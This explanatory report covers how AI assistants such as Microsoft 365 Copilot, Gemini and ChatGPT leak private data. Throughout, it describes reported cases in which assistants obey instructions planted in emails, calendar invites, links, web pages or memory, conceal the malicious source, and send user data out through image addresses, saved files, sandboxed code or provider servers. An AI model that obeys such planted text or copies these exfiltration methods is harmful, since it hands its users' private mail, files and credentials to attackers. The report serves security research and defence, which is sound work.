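# How AI Assistants Leak Private Information and How Companies Treat the Leaks as Security Vulnerabilities

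## What an AI assistant can read and what counts as a leak

AI assistants are products that connect a language model to a person's own data. Microsoft 365 Copilot, Google's Gemini and ChatGPT with connected apps can search a user's email, open files, check a calendar and read workplace chats. Many assistants can also act on what they find, such as by sending a reply. The language model can't reach any of this data without connectors, which are links that let the assistant read from another service or act in it. Since 2023, researchers have found many cases in which private material passed through an assistant to someone who should not have had it. Companies now handle many of these cases much as they handle flaws in ordinary software. An outsider reports the problem, the company fixes it, and sometimes the company pays the finder or publishes a record.

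### The path of a request

When an employee types "summarise this week's mail about the budget" into Copilot, the request first goes to software that Microsoft calls an orchestrator, which coordinates the steps, runs safety checks and logs the exchange for later audits. The orchestrator then looks for relevant material, a step known as grounding. According to Microsoft's training material, it searches Microsoft Graph, the layer that connects an organisation's emails, chats, calendar events, documents and meetings. For the budget request, it might find nine emails, a spreadsheet and a calendar entry for Thursday's review.

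Copilot adds this material to the employee's request and sends both to the language model. Everything the model receives is its context: the request, the retrieved documents, the results of any tools, and any memories the assistant has stored from earlier conversations. The model writes a summary from the context, and Copilot returns it to the app and keeps the exchange in the user's chat history, according to Microsoft's guide to the product's architecture. A search selected the nine emails, not the employee, and anyone who knows the employee's address can add to the emails it searches by sending one.

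Many requests end there. If the employee adds "and send it to Dana", the model needs a tool, which lets the assistant affect things outside the conversation as well as read. The model writes a structured request that names the tool and supplies the inputs (here a recipient and a text). The software around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the context so that the model can continue. Tools can also fetch a web page, save a file or run code.

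Copilot can reach only what the signed-in user is allowed to reach, so an intern's Copilot cannot open the board's files unless the intern can. Microsoft notes that running inside an organisation's Microsoft 365 service doesn't give Copilot a view of the whole organisation. Users can also turn off all its access to work data with a control that Microsoft calls Work IQ.

But these permissions only limit what the assistant can read, not where the material goes next. Employees may also have access to more than they realise, such as a folder that a colleague shared with the entire company three years ago and forgot about. Nobody would have come across that folder by hand, but a search can find it in seconds. Copilot also respects multifactor authentication, which makes it hard for a stranger to sign in as the employee, but a stranger whose text gets into the assistant's context doesn't need to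 sign in.

### What counts as a leak

From here on, a leak means that private data reaches someone not entitled to it without the user's approval. This wording is close to that of Google's reward program for AI flaws, which SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* paraphrases as covering attacks that "leak sensitive information without user approval". The assistant leaks the budget summary if it sends it to a supplier because of a line in the supplier's own email, but not if it sends it to Dana at the employee's request.

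The user can also be the wrong recipient. If an employee asks about the budget and gets back a paragraph from a colleague's salary review, that is a leak, though it requires a slightly broader definition because the missing approval is the colleague's rather than the user's.

Leaks come about in three ways, and they call for different repairs.

An outsider may steer the assistant. The newest published case dates from 3 December 2026, when *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three such attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, found by the security company Cato Networks. An email arrived in the user's inbox. When the user later made a normal Copilot request, Copilot retrieved the email along with other material, and work data went to a server the attacker controlled. These attacks are called "zero-click" because the user did not have to open the email or click on anything; a "one-click" attack needs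 the victim to follow a link. Microsoft closed the three paths between 17 September and 15 November, and Cato knew of no use against real victims, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026).

An assistant can leak information without an attacker when ordinary software or permissions fail. Someone might set a sharing rule too broadly, or a bug might make the assistant ignore the label that should have kept it out of confidential mail. The assistant then does what its user asked and reveals information that should have been blocked. Engineers have decades of experience fixing such failures.

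The assistant may also misjudge who should see something. Even when permissions are correct and nobody has tampered with anything, it can put a client's medical history into a note to the whole team because the history seemed relevant. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a cruder example, in which a coding assistant couldn't find a configuration file during a routine code review, so it collected all of the computer's variables instead and exposed live passwords. It is hard to say how to patch such a leak, since the assistant broke no access rule.

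A real incident can fit more than one category. In the Copilot attacks of 2026, an outsider steered the assistant, but AIAIAI.FYI also notes that a documented block on outgoing traffic did not work, which is an ordinary software failure.

This report covers leaks of material that an assistant fetches while helping a user, which are distinct from leaks of training data. Language models sometimes memorise passages from the text they were trained on, and people have found ways to make models reproduce them. Private data leaked this way comes from the model itself, and the person it concerns may never have used an assistant. Google (2023) made training data extraction a separate category when it set out which AI attacks outsiders could report. Microsoft says it also keeps the two kinds of data apart for Copilot, by not training public models on a customer's company data.

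### Injection, jailbreaks and the vocabulary of security

Outsiders usually steer an assistant through indirect prompt injection. The attacker has no access to the system but writes something that the system will later process and treat as an instruction, as David C explained for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. In the budget example, the attacker could be anyone whose email the search might retrieve.

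People often confuse indirect prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user tries to make a model produce content it is meant to refuse. Jailbreaking usually results in an embarrassing answer on the user's own screen, whereas indirect prompt injection makes the user the victim. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", complains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss the subject because they don't see a vendor's embarrassment as their problem.

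Descriptions of the companies' own rules show the same confusion. SecurityWeek lists prompt injections and jailbreaks among the things Google's AI reward program excludes. But *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, by Google employees Kotheimer and Di Bartolo, describes the program as covering data exfiltration caused by indirect prompt injection. Most likely, Google decides whether to pay based on what the injection does. It would treat an injection that sends out a victim's mail as a security flaw, but consider it a content problem if the model only says something odd.

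Data exfiltration is the transfer of private data to someone not entitled to it. Willison uses the word "exfiltration" but doubts that most readers know it. When an attacker is involved, "theft" means nearly the same thing.

A vulnerability reward program, or bug bounty, is a company's published offer to pay outsiders who report flaws that meet its rules. Google announced one dedicated to AI on 6 October 2025, after paying more than $430,000 for AI-related reports under earlier programs (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025, *How we're securing the AI frontier*). A CVE is an entry in a public catalogue that gives each recorded vulnerability its own number, so that the finder, the vendor and the customers know they are discussing the same flaw. EchoLeak, an earlier zero-click leak from Copilot that was fixed by June 2025, is CVE-2025-32711 (Willison, 2025).

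### The confused deputy

The underlying problem is older than language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a story, which Hardy called "nearly true", from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that turns written code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The engineers had given the compiler permission to write files in its own directory so that it could store usage statistics there. That directory also held Tymshare's billing records.

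One user named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output. The user did not have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and allowed the write, which overwrote the billing records.

Each piece of code had been correct when written. Hardy argued that the problem arose because the compiler "serves two masters", carrying some authority from each with no way to keep the two apart. His remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. A customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer who has no capability for the billing records cannot make the compiler write to them.

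An assistant that reads mail is in much the same position as the compiler. It holds the employee's authority over the mailbox, and it takes in text from everyone who writes to the employee. When a stranger's sentence steers it, the stranger borrows that authority. (Tymshare lost its records and nobody stole them, but the misuse of authority is the same.)

David C makes the same comparison but is more pessimistic, because engineers can repair a classical confused deputy. A language model only predicts the next piece of text from the text so far, and nothing in that process separates orders from material to read. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume that the confusion will sometimes happen and to limit the damage it can do.

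### Three conditions for theft

The potential harm depends on what else the assistant can do. Willison lists three conditions that together form what he calls the "lethal trifecta": the assistant has access to private data, it is exposed to untrusted content (text or images that an attacker controls), and it can communicate with the outside. When all three are present, an attacker can get the assistant to fetch the private data and send it out.

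Google published an example of such a leak with its reward program. According to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, an injected prompt makes an assistant summarise all of a victim's email and send the summary to the attacker's account.

Disconnecting the mailbox removes the private data. The assistant may still follow the planted instruction, but it has no mail to summarise. Limiting the assistant to text that the user wrote or checked removes the untrusted content, so the attacker has nowhere to plant the instruction. If both remain but the assistant cannot send data to anyone else, it reads the hostile text and may obey it, but it shows the summary of the victim's email only to the victim, and the attacker gets nothing.

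The three conditions describe only data theft by an outsider, so they don't cover exposure through the forgotten company-wide folder. An assistant with no way to send data out can also still give its user a distorted answer, or delete messages if it is able to.

The three are also harder to separate in practice than in theory. A mailbox contains both private data and untrusted content, because anyone can send an email to it, so an assistant that summarises mail already has two of the three. Sometimes a single connector provides all three. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It could read public posts that anyone can write, read private code, and publish proposed changes.

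Vendors have therefore made most of their repairs to the remaining condition, the route by which data leaves. Willison lists fourteen cases between April 2023 and February 2025, in products that include ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Anthropic's Claude app. He reports that the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking that route. He also thinks the possible routes are almost limitless, since any tool that can make a web request can send data out. Microsoft had to close three paths in Copilot in the autumn of 2026, which suggests he was right. Vendors also can't do much to protect people who connect tools from several sources themselves and create all three conditions without noticing.

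David C relays a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model is processing someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant that had just read a supplier's email could then no longer send mail on the employee's behalf. This would block the attack in Google's example, but it would also block the employee's reasonable request to send the summary to Dana.

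## How a stranger's text becomes an instruction to the assistant

The language model doesn't reliably separate the employee's words from the supplier's because both reach it in the same form. This makes it unsafe for the employee to have a summary sent to Dana.

### One stream of text

Copilot's software joins everything in the context of the budget request into one sequence and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses all the tokens so far to calculate which one is likely to come next, adds it, and repeats this until the summary is complete. The employee's "summarise this week's mail" and the supplier's "please confirm by Friday" both go through the same calculation.

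Developers label parts of the text, for example as the user's request or a retrieved email, and train models to give the user's request more weight. But the labels are tokens like the rest of the text, and training only makes some responses more likely than others. Even if a model ignored a planted instruction 99 times in 100, an attacker who sent a hundred emails would succeed once on average.

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when most people assumed the attacker was the person typing into the chatbot. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker is someone else, and gave the first academic account of it. They argued that retrieval "blurs the line between data and instructions", so letting a model read a stranger's document is a little like running a stranger's program.

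They tested the idea on Bing's chatbot, on code-completion tools, and on mock applications they had built. Bing's chatbot in the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser could read whatever page the user had open, and they found that instructions on the page could steer it.

Other parts of the paper were forecasts. Greshake and colleagues described an attack on an assistant that reads a person's email, looks up personal data and sends messages, when such assistants were only starting to appear. They also warned that an assistant might copy planted text into its memory, where it would remain after the conversation ended. Researchers have since demonstrated both on products the public uses.

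### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Security engineers new to this problem tend to think of SQL injection. SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. If a website builds a query by pasting in whatever a visitor types into a search box, a visitor who types SQL instead of a search term may get the database to run it, and can then read or change other people's records.

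Engineers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The programmer writes the command in advance and leaves a gap for the visitor's text, which travels to the database separately. The database never treats that text as a command, whatever it contains. According to David C, SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites because engineers adopted better defaults after a decade of breaches.

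Writing for the National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that prompt injection has no such cure. A database handles commands and data differently, so engineers can enforce the distinction. With a language model, developers can scan for suspicious text, train the model to prefer its own instructions, or mark which passages are data, but each of these methods adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C thinks prompt injection may well never have a complete fix, and expects a wave of breaches like the earlier one if companies build products as though it had been fixed. The advice for organisations that can't tolerate the remaining risk is to consider not using a language model.

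The argument holds for the models that companies use today, and the way people use assistants also supports it, regardless of how models process tokens. A parameterised query works because the programmer knows in advance which part is the command and which part is data. People who use assistants often don't make that distinction. An employee who tells Copilot to "deal with Dana's email" wants it to find Dana's requests and carry some of them out. Even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would have to treat some of the data as instructions and work out which ones the employee would have wanted it to follow.

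The argument is weaker as a forecast because it doesn't rule out a different kind of model, and David C speaks only of "a good chance." It also applies only to the model, not the whole product. Ordinary code around the model can block mail to an unknown address whatever the model outputs, and David C recommends such safeguards.

### Emails, invitations and documents

An attacker still has to get text in front of the model, and email is the simplest way. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) used emails, calendar invitations and shared documents to demonstrate 14 attacks on Google's Gemini apps and the Gemini-powered version of Google Assistant. They ran all the attacks on their own accounts.

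In the email version, the attacker's message does nothing until the user asks about recent mail and Gemini retrieves it along with the other messages. Across the 14 attacks, Gemini passed a user's emails and meetings to an outsider, deleted calendar events, started streaming video of the user over Zoom, and opened an apartment's windows.

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. By late June, Google had added several defences, including more requests for user confirmation before sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses, and classifiers to detect injected instructions. Google's statement thanked the researchers but called their techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks working on live products.

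The ReLeak attacks on Copilot, also reported in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026), show that email remained a usable route late in 2026. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda has found criminals sending phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as people.

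A calendar invitation works in much the same way, because a stranger can send one and the assistant reads it when the user asks about the day ahead. Nassi and colleagues used invitations this way in 2025. Another security company, Miggo, published a second case in January 2026, which SiliconANGLE covered on the 19th in *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026).

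SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* describes an attack in which the victim received a calendar invitation containing instructions for Gemini. When the victim later asked Gemini an ordinary question about their schedule, it read the invitation and followed the instructions. It summarised the victim's meetings, including the private ones, in a new calendar event that the attacker could open, and gave the victim a harmless answer. Google confirmed the flaw and fixed it.

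Miggo's explanation fits David C's argument closely. People often ask assistants to summarise their meetings and create events, so nothing in the request was harmful in itself. It became theft because of who had written it and who could read the result, and the wording shows neither. Google had announced its new defences about seven months before Miggo published, so they had probably not closed the calendar route.

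Shared documents are a slower route because people ask about them less often than they ask about mail. In the Gemini study, the attacker shared a file, and the planted text took effect once the user asked about recent Google Docs. An attacker using a web page doesn't need the user's address, since the user brings the page to the assistant by asking for a summary. Greshake and colleagues' sidebar test was an early case, and a 2026 case in Copilot was more lasting. The number of routes keeps growing as assistants read more. *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications* (Fadilpašić, June 2026) reported that notifications on Android phones could carry instructions into Gemini.

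### Links that carry a request

Some assistants accept a request contained in a link, much as a link to a search engine can contain a search. In 2026 the data security company Varonis published three cases, called Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch, in which a single click on such a link let an attacker steal data from Copilot.

SearchLeak affected Copilot Enterprise Search, the part of Microsoft 365 Copilot that searches a company's emails, meetings and files. The attacker sent the victim a link by email or chat. When the victim clicked it, Copilot opened, treated the request in the link as though the victim had typed it, and searched the victim's mailbox. The result went to a server the attacker controlled. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* notes that the victim never typed a request, entered a password or clicked again. The link led to a genuine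 Microsoft address, so filters that check where links go were unlikely to stop it.

The attacker could reach whatever the victim could reach through Copilot. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) lists email contents, meeting details and attendees, and company files such as salary records and acquisition plans. Taler, the Varonis researcher whom Microsoft credits with the discovery, emphasizes security codes and password-reset links. These often sit in an inbox while they are still valid, and an attacker who gets one in time may be able to take over a different account. Taler's published example takes only the title of a single email. It is reasonable to infer the wider access from Copilot's permissions, but Varonis did not publish a demonstration of theft on that scale.

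Microsoft recorded the flaw as CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June 2026. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) rates it critical, reports no exploitation, and says the company has fully mitigated the problem on its side, leaving customers with nothing to install. It does not describe the repair. The attack needed the link and two other weaknesses, both familiar kinds of web flaw that let the result out. Repairing any one of the three would have stopped the theft, so the record doesn't show whether Enterprise Search still runs requests that arrive in links.

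Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a similar flaw in Copilot Personal, the consumer version. Here too, the victim clicked a link that opened Copilot in a session where they were already signed in. Copilot would normally have shown the request and waited for the victim to press Enter, but it ran the request as soon as the page loaded and kept going even if the victim closed the tab immediately.

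The data an attacker could take depended on which apps the victim had connected to Copilot. Copilot could search a linked Gmail, Google Drive, Google Calendar or OneDrive account, as well as its own chat history and stored memories. In tests, Varonis got Copilot to retrieve the full text of an email that contained a password, and to send data from a connected mailbox to an outside server. If the victim had connected no apps, the attacker could get only what the victim had shared with Copilot itself, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*.

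Varonis stresses that neither Gmail nor the system for granting access to it had failed, because the victim had given Copilot permission to read the mailbox. The designers had assumed that only the user would tell Copilot to use that permission, but the link let someone else do so.

Varonis told Microsoft about CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft released the fix about eight months later, on 18 August 2026. The record, CVE-2026-24301, again lists the flaw as fully mitigated with no known exploitation, and TechRadar again could not determine what Microsoft had changed. Microsoft credits three people with finding the flaw, including one from Varonis and one from Microsoft. If they found it independently, it was not especially hard to find, and eight months was a long time to leave it open.

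Reprompt, the earliest of the three, also affected Copilot Personal. Varonis reported it to Microsoft in August 2025, and Microsoft patched it in January 2026. Varonis has also described a one-click leak in an assistant made by Atlassian, a workplace software company.

The link cases, however, need a different repair from the email cases. A planted email is data that the model treats as an instruction. A request in a link arrives where the user's own instructions go, so the model is right to treat it as an instruction. The flaw is that the product submits the request as if the user had written it, which even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would not fix. The product should instead show the request and run nothing until the user presses Enter. David C's pessimism therefore doesn't extend to this route, which engineers can close as they would any other software flaw.

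Microsoft classified SearchLeak and CoSnitch as "command injection", a class of ordinary software weakness related to SQL injection. That label seems about right for the links, but it fits the other part of CoSnitch much less well.

### False entries in memory

That other part began when the victim asked Copilot to summarise a web page that an attacker had prepared. Copilot followed an instruction in the page to save an entry in the victim's stored memory, and returned a normal-looking summary.

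Memory saves people from having to repeat themselves. An assistant might store a note that its user works in accounts and likes short answers, and its software then adds that note to the context of later conversations. If a stranger's web page causes the assistant to store a false note, the software adds that too. The next session's context includes the note but not the web page, so nothing shows that a stranger wrote it.

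Varonis writes that the entry persists "forever", although the user can delete it in the memory settings, where few people look. The text is stored in Copilot's memory of the user and nobody has broken into the account, so changing the password or signing out of every device doesn't help.

There is less evidence that such entries leak data than there is for the other routes. Varonis showed that a page could write to memory, and gave an example in which a false entry led Copilot to describe a known security flaw as harmless. It also warned that an entry could make Copilot forward its outputs to someone else, but described no test in which that happened. In 2025, Nassi and colleagues treated lasting changes to Gemini's memory as a separate class of attack. Researchers have shown that false memories can alter an assistant's later answers, and data theft in a later session is a plausible next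 step.

### What the victim has to do

Security researchers sort these attacks by how much the victim has to do, but they use "zero-click" rather loosely. Nassi and colleagues scored attacks from 3, for no involvement, down to 0, for a great deal, such as supplying information. An attack that requires the victim to ask to see recent emails or upcoming meetings scores 2, because people do this constantly, while one that requires them to ask about recent Google Docs scores 1.

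By that measure, many attacks described as zero-click would score 2. SecurityWeek describes the Miggo attack as working "without user interaction", yet it depended on the victim asking Gemini about the schedule. The looser usage is defensible because asking an assistant about the day's meetings isn't unwise. But a zero-click attack in this looser sense may sit in a mailbox for weeks without effect if the user never asks a question that retrieves it. A one-click attack, by contrast, runs as soon as the user clicks, and the attacker chooses the whole request.

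The standard formula for scoring severity, CVSS, puts a price on the click. Microsoft's score for SearchLeak was 6.5 out of 10, which takes into account that the victim had to act. With every other rating unchanged and no action needed, the formula gives 7.5. (The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reported that the US National Vulnerability Database had in fact scored it 7.5, but The Next Web checked the entry and found 6.5 there too.)

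Treating an attack as less serious because it needs a click makes sense if the click gives the victim a real chance to refuse. SearchLeak gave victims little chance, because its link led to Microsoft and employers teach people to check whether a link leads to a site they trust. Varonis advises Copilot users to read a ready-made request before it runs. That is good advice in general, but it would have been useless against CoSnitch, where the request ran as soon as the user opened the link. A wary person can still ignore an unexpected link. Against a planted email or invitation, almost the only precaution a user can take is to disconnect the assistant from the mailbox or calendar, which removes most of the reason for having an assistant.

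## How private data leaves through images, files, code and web requests

An assistant that obeys a planted instruction leaks private data to an outsider only when some piece of software sends the data to a computer that the attacker controls. Loading a picture can be enough. To show a picture, a browser requests it from a server, and the request includes the picture's web address. That address can contain other data, just as the address of a search results page usually contains the search terms. Whoever runs the server can log every address that browsers request from it, so any private data in the address reaches that person as soon as a browser loads the picture. Marketers have long used the same principle to learn whether someone has opened an email.

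Many of an assistant's useful features produce requests like this. When an assistant shows an image, the user's browser fetches it. When it saves a document, other services may scan or preview the file. Code that it runs may be able to contact a server, and researching a question on the web requires contacting servers. None of these features is obviously a way to send data to someone else. In the Gemini calendar case, creating an event was enough to leak data, because the attacker could open the event.

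Whether anyone could notice such a leak depends largely on which computer makes the request. Employers can usually log requests from an employee's laptop, because these cross the company network, but not requests that start in a Microsoft or OpenAI data centre.

### EchoLeak

Aim Labs, the research department of the security company Aim Security, discovered EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. According to BeyondMachines' *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot AI called EchoLeak enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft fixed it in May by changing its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* dates the public report to 11 June.

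*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' own account of the vulnerability. An outside attacker sent an email to someone whose employer used Copilot. The employee didn't need to open it. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot retrieved the email along with other material. The model followed the instructions in the email, took private data from its context and wrote it into the address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser automatically tried to load the image, which sent the data to the attacker's server.

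In an earlier version, the employee had to click a link in Copilot's answer. The image mattered because it made the click unnecessary.

The attack could take anything in Copilot's context. Ravia lists the chat history, whatever Copilot had fetched from the employee's mail, files and Teams chats, and preloaded details such as the names of the user and the organisation. Copilot fetches only what seems relevant to a request, so the context holds less than everything the employee could open. But when an employee asks about an acquisition, Copilot fetches documents about it, and the attack could take those.

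Restricting Copilot to employees didn't help, because anyone could send them email. Four other Microsoft protections also failed: a filter to catch planted instructions, a step that removed outside links from answers, a browser rule that limited where images could come from, and source references that told the user which documents Copilot had used. If either the link removal or the browser rule had worked, the attacker would have received nothing, even if the model had obeyed the email.

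Ravia calls EchoLeak the first zero-click attack on a major AI product. Willison's list of similar thefts goes back to April 2023, but Ravia means that earlier attacks either required the user to point the chatbot at a hostile page or file, or gave the attacker only a limited kind of data. EchoLeak had neither restriction, although it still depended on the employee asking something that made Copilot retrieve the email.

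The employee was unlikely to notice the attack. The email could stay unread, and the researchers also got Copilot to omit it from the sources under its answer. The employer had a slightly better chance of noticing, because the email in a company mailbox and the request from a company browser could both have left traces. But someone would have had to know what to look for among the many requests a Microsoft 365 page makes in a working day. According to Ravia, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack, as far as the team knew.

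Aim Labs knew of no affected customers, and Ravia writes that Microsoft had confirmed there were none. BeyondMachines is more cautious, reporting Microsoft's position as no evidence of real-world use. The cautious wording is easier to defend because an attack designed to look like normal use is hard to rule out afterwards. This is true even for Microsoft, which runs Copilot and could search its records in a way that no customer could.

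### What "LLM scope violation" means

The EchoLeak team named the central step of the attack "LLM scope violation" (LLM is short for large language model). Ravia defines it as a case where an attacker's instructions in untrusted input make the model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. In EchoLeak, the untrusted input was an email from outside the company, and the trusted data was what Copilot had fetched from inside it. Security engineers try to give each part of a system only the access it needs, and by that standard an outsider's email should not affect what Copilot does with internal files.

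Although "indirect prompt injection" already covers the case, Ravia supports coining a more specific term by pointing to the buffer overflow, an old family of flaws in which a program writes more data than fits in the space set aside for it. Engineers gave a separate name to overflows in one region of memory, the stack, and that helped them build a specific defence. The program keeps a known value next to the space and checks whether anything has overwritten it. A precise name for what happened in Copilot might likewise help engineers build a specific check. They could rely less on filters, which are unreliable at judging whether an email looks hostile, and check whether text from outside controls what happens to internal data.

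That test is better, but ordinary work often fails it. Suppose a supplier writes to ask what budget the company has approved for an order, and an employee tells Copilot to draft a reply. The employee wants an outsider's text to lead Copilot to internal data. The instruction is probably explicit consent to look up the budget, but it is much less clear that it covers the other figures in the same spreadsheet. A product that refused every request combining outside text with internal data would be of little use for correspondence.

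The idea seems more workable at the exit. Software there can check whether internal material is about to go to someone the user hasn't named, and it doesn't have to guess what the supplier meant. (Aim Labs had a commercial interest in the term, since it had developed a product to block scope violations. The distinction is still a useful one.)

### ReLeak and its three ways out

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025. Aim's team, now called Cato AI Labs, reported three new zero-click attacks on Copilot to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Simonovich published them on 3 December as ReLeak, and the title presents them as a follow-up to EchoLeak.

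Each attack began as EchoLeak had, with an unread email followed by an ordinary question to Copilot. The attacks differed in how the data got out. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) describes each route.

The first route again used an image. Copilot put confidential information into an image address, and when the employee's browser loaded the image, Microsoft's search service, Bing, fetched it and passed the data to the attacker's server. Microsoft fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-124115, on 15 November. On its own network, the employer could have seen a laptop contacting Bing, which is routine, but only Microsoft could have seen Bing send the data to the attacker.

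Microsoft had encountered a similar problem before in SearchLeak, which used a similar channel but required a click, according to the Russian news report *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026). Microsoft had declared SearchLeak fully mitigated in June, but its fix did not block every version of the channel.

In the second route, Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF document containing a link with confidential data in it, and saved the document to OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's file stores. Microsoft's background services processed the file and requested the link, which sent the data out. Antipov reports that in tests this happened one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the document. The flaw, CVE-2026-124132, was fixed on 11 November.

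Closing the chat window therefore did not protect the employee, and the request that carried the data never touched the employer's network. However, the document was in the company's own storage, where an employee might have noticed the unfamiliar file or an investigator might have found it by searching for odd links. By then, the data would have leaked some time earlier.

The third route was the Python code that Copilot can write and run, for example to total the columns of a spreadsheet. Copilot runs this code in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from everything else. The researchers got a program in the sandbox to send confidential data directly to an outside server. Microsoft rated this flaw, CVE-2026-78501, as critical and fixed it first, on 17 September.

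An employer had even less chance of catching this flaw. The sandbox runs on Microsoft's servers, and Microsoft guaranteed in its documentation that no network traffic could enter or leave it, according to Antipov. A security team that had read the documentation carefully would have considered the sandbox safe. Assistants that companies build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can use the same code tool, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected them.

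### Cato's verdict and Microsoft's response

Faisal quotes Cato as saying that, a year after EchoLeak, "too little progress has been made". Cato's reasons were that Copilot still couldn't reliably distinguish untrusted content from legitimate instructions, and that Microsoft's protections against planted instructions stopped none of the three attacks.

The verdict looks fair on the first half of the problem, getting the model to obey a stranger. The same team used the same kind of opening against the same product and succeeded again. However, three successes don't show how many attempts failed or how much harder the work had become. The researchers also had help from AI agents, which Antipov says drew up tests and adjusted them after each refusal. Copilot may have improved at the same time as the tools for attacking it. Cato also sells security products for AI, so it benefits when customers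 conclude that Microsoft's protections are not enough.

Microsoft had closed the path that EchoLeak used, but Copilot had meanwhile gained new abilities, and Faisal describes each one as a new way for data to leave. If so, Microsoft could close every reported path and still end the year with more open paths than it had at the start. A count of fixes would be a misleading measure of progress unless someone also counted the features added in the same period.

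Microsoft fixed all three flaws on its own servers, and its advisory said that customers needed to do nothing. The code route took between four and a little over seven weeks to fix, depending on when in the reporting period Cato sent that report. Fixing it first makes some sense because it connected directly to the outside, but the file and image routes stayed open for roughly 12 to 16 weeks after Microsoft learned of them.

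When Faisal wrote on 5 December, two of the three CVE entries were still marked "reserved", meaning the numbers existed but the full records had not appeared. Customers could check Cato's account against an official record for only one of the three flaws.

Cato knew of no affected customers or real attacks. The summary at the top of Faisal's article attributes a stronger claim to Microsoft, that no customers were affected, but the article itself gives only Cato's weaker statement. The difference matters more here than it did for EchoLeak because a victim would have had very little evidence to report. Two of the three routes bypassed the customer's network, and the third ended at Bing.

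### When the provider's own servers carry the data

An attack before the one on Copilot also made the assistant's provider unknowingly send private data to the attacker. The security company Radware described this attack, ShadowLeak, in September 2025. It targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that spends several minutes gathering material and then writes a report. Users can let Deep Research read a connected Gmail account as well as the web. The attacker sent the user an email containing planted instructions. When the user later asked Deep Research to work through the mailbox, it read the email and followed the instructions, putting personal data from other messages into a web request to the attacker's server. OpenAI fixed the flaw before Radware published its findings.

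EchoLeak required the user's browser to load something, but in ShadowLeak the request came from OpenAI's servers, so it bypassed the user's computer and any web filter run by an employer. The planted email remained in the mailbox and was probably the only trace the user could find. Only OpenAI could have seen the data leave.

Unlike a browsing tool, ChatGPT's code tool was not meant to contact the web. Like Copilot, ChatGPT runs code in closed-off environments, which OpenAI calls containers. The security company Check Point has twice found ways for data to escape from them.

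Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (30 March 2026) described a path from the container to the public internet that could send a user's messages and uploaded files to an attacker. The attack could begin when the user pasted in a hostile prompt or used a custom version of ChatGPT built to misuse the path, so it required more action from the victim than an attack through an unread email. OpenAI had already found the underlying problem itself and finished fixing it on 20 February, according to VPNCentral's *ChatGPT flaw allowed silent data exfiltration*.

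Security MEA's *ChatGPT Data‑Leak Flaw Forces Rethink of AI Vendor Security* describes the leak as happening without the user's knowledge or consent. Asking ChatGPT whether data had leaked would have been a poor check, because a model has no information about a transfer made by the software around it unless its context includes a record of that transfer.

In Check Point's second finding, from 8 September 2026, data could leave the victim's container without travelling over the internet. When containers needed extra software, those belonging to different customers all fetched it from the same internal service. OffSeq's *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox* (2026), a machine-generated summary of Check Point's post, explains that this service could carry messages between containers that were supposed to be isolated. An attacker with an ordinary ChatGPT account could use it to send hidden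 tasks to a victim's session and get the results back.

The attacker still had to get a first instruction into the victim's session, for example through a shared conversation or a custom version of ChatGPT. After that, the session could use whatever the victim had connected. OffSeq mentions emails, past conversations and files, depending on the victim's permissions. The hidden task ran alongside the victim's own request and did not appear in the conversation.

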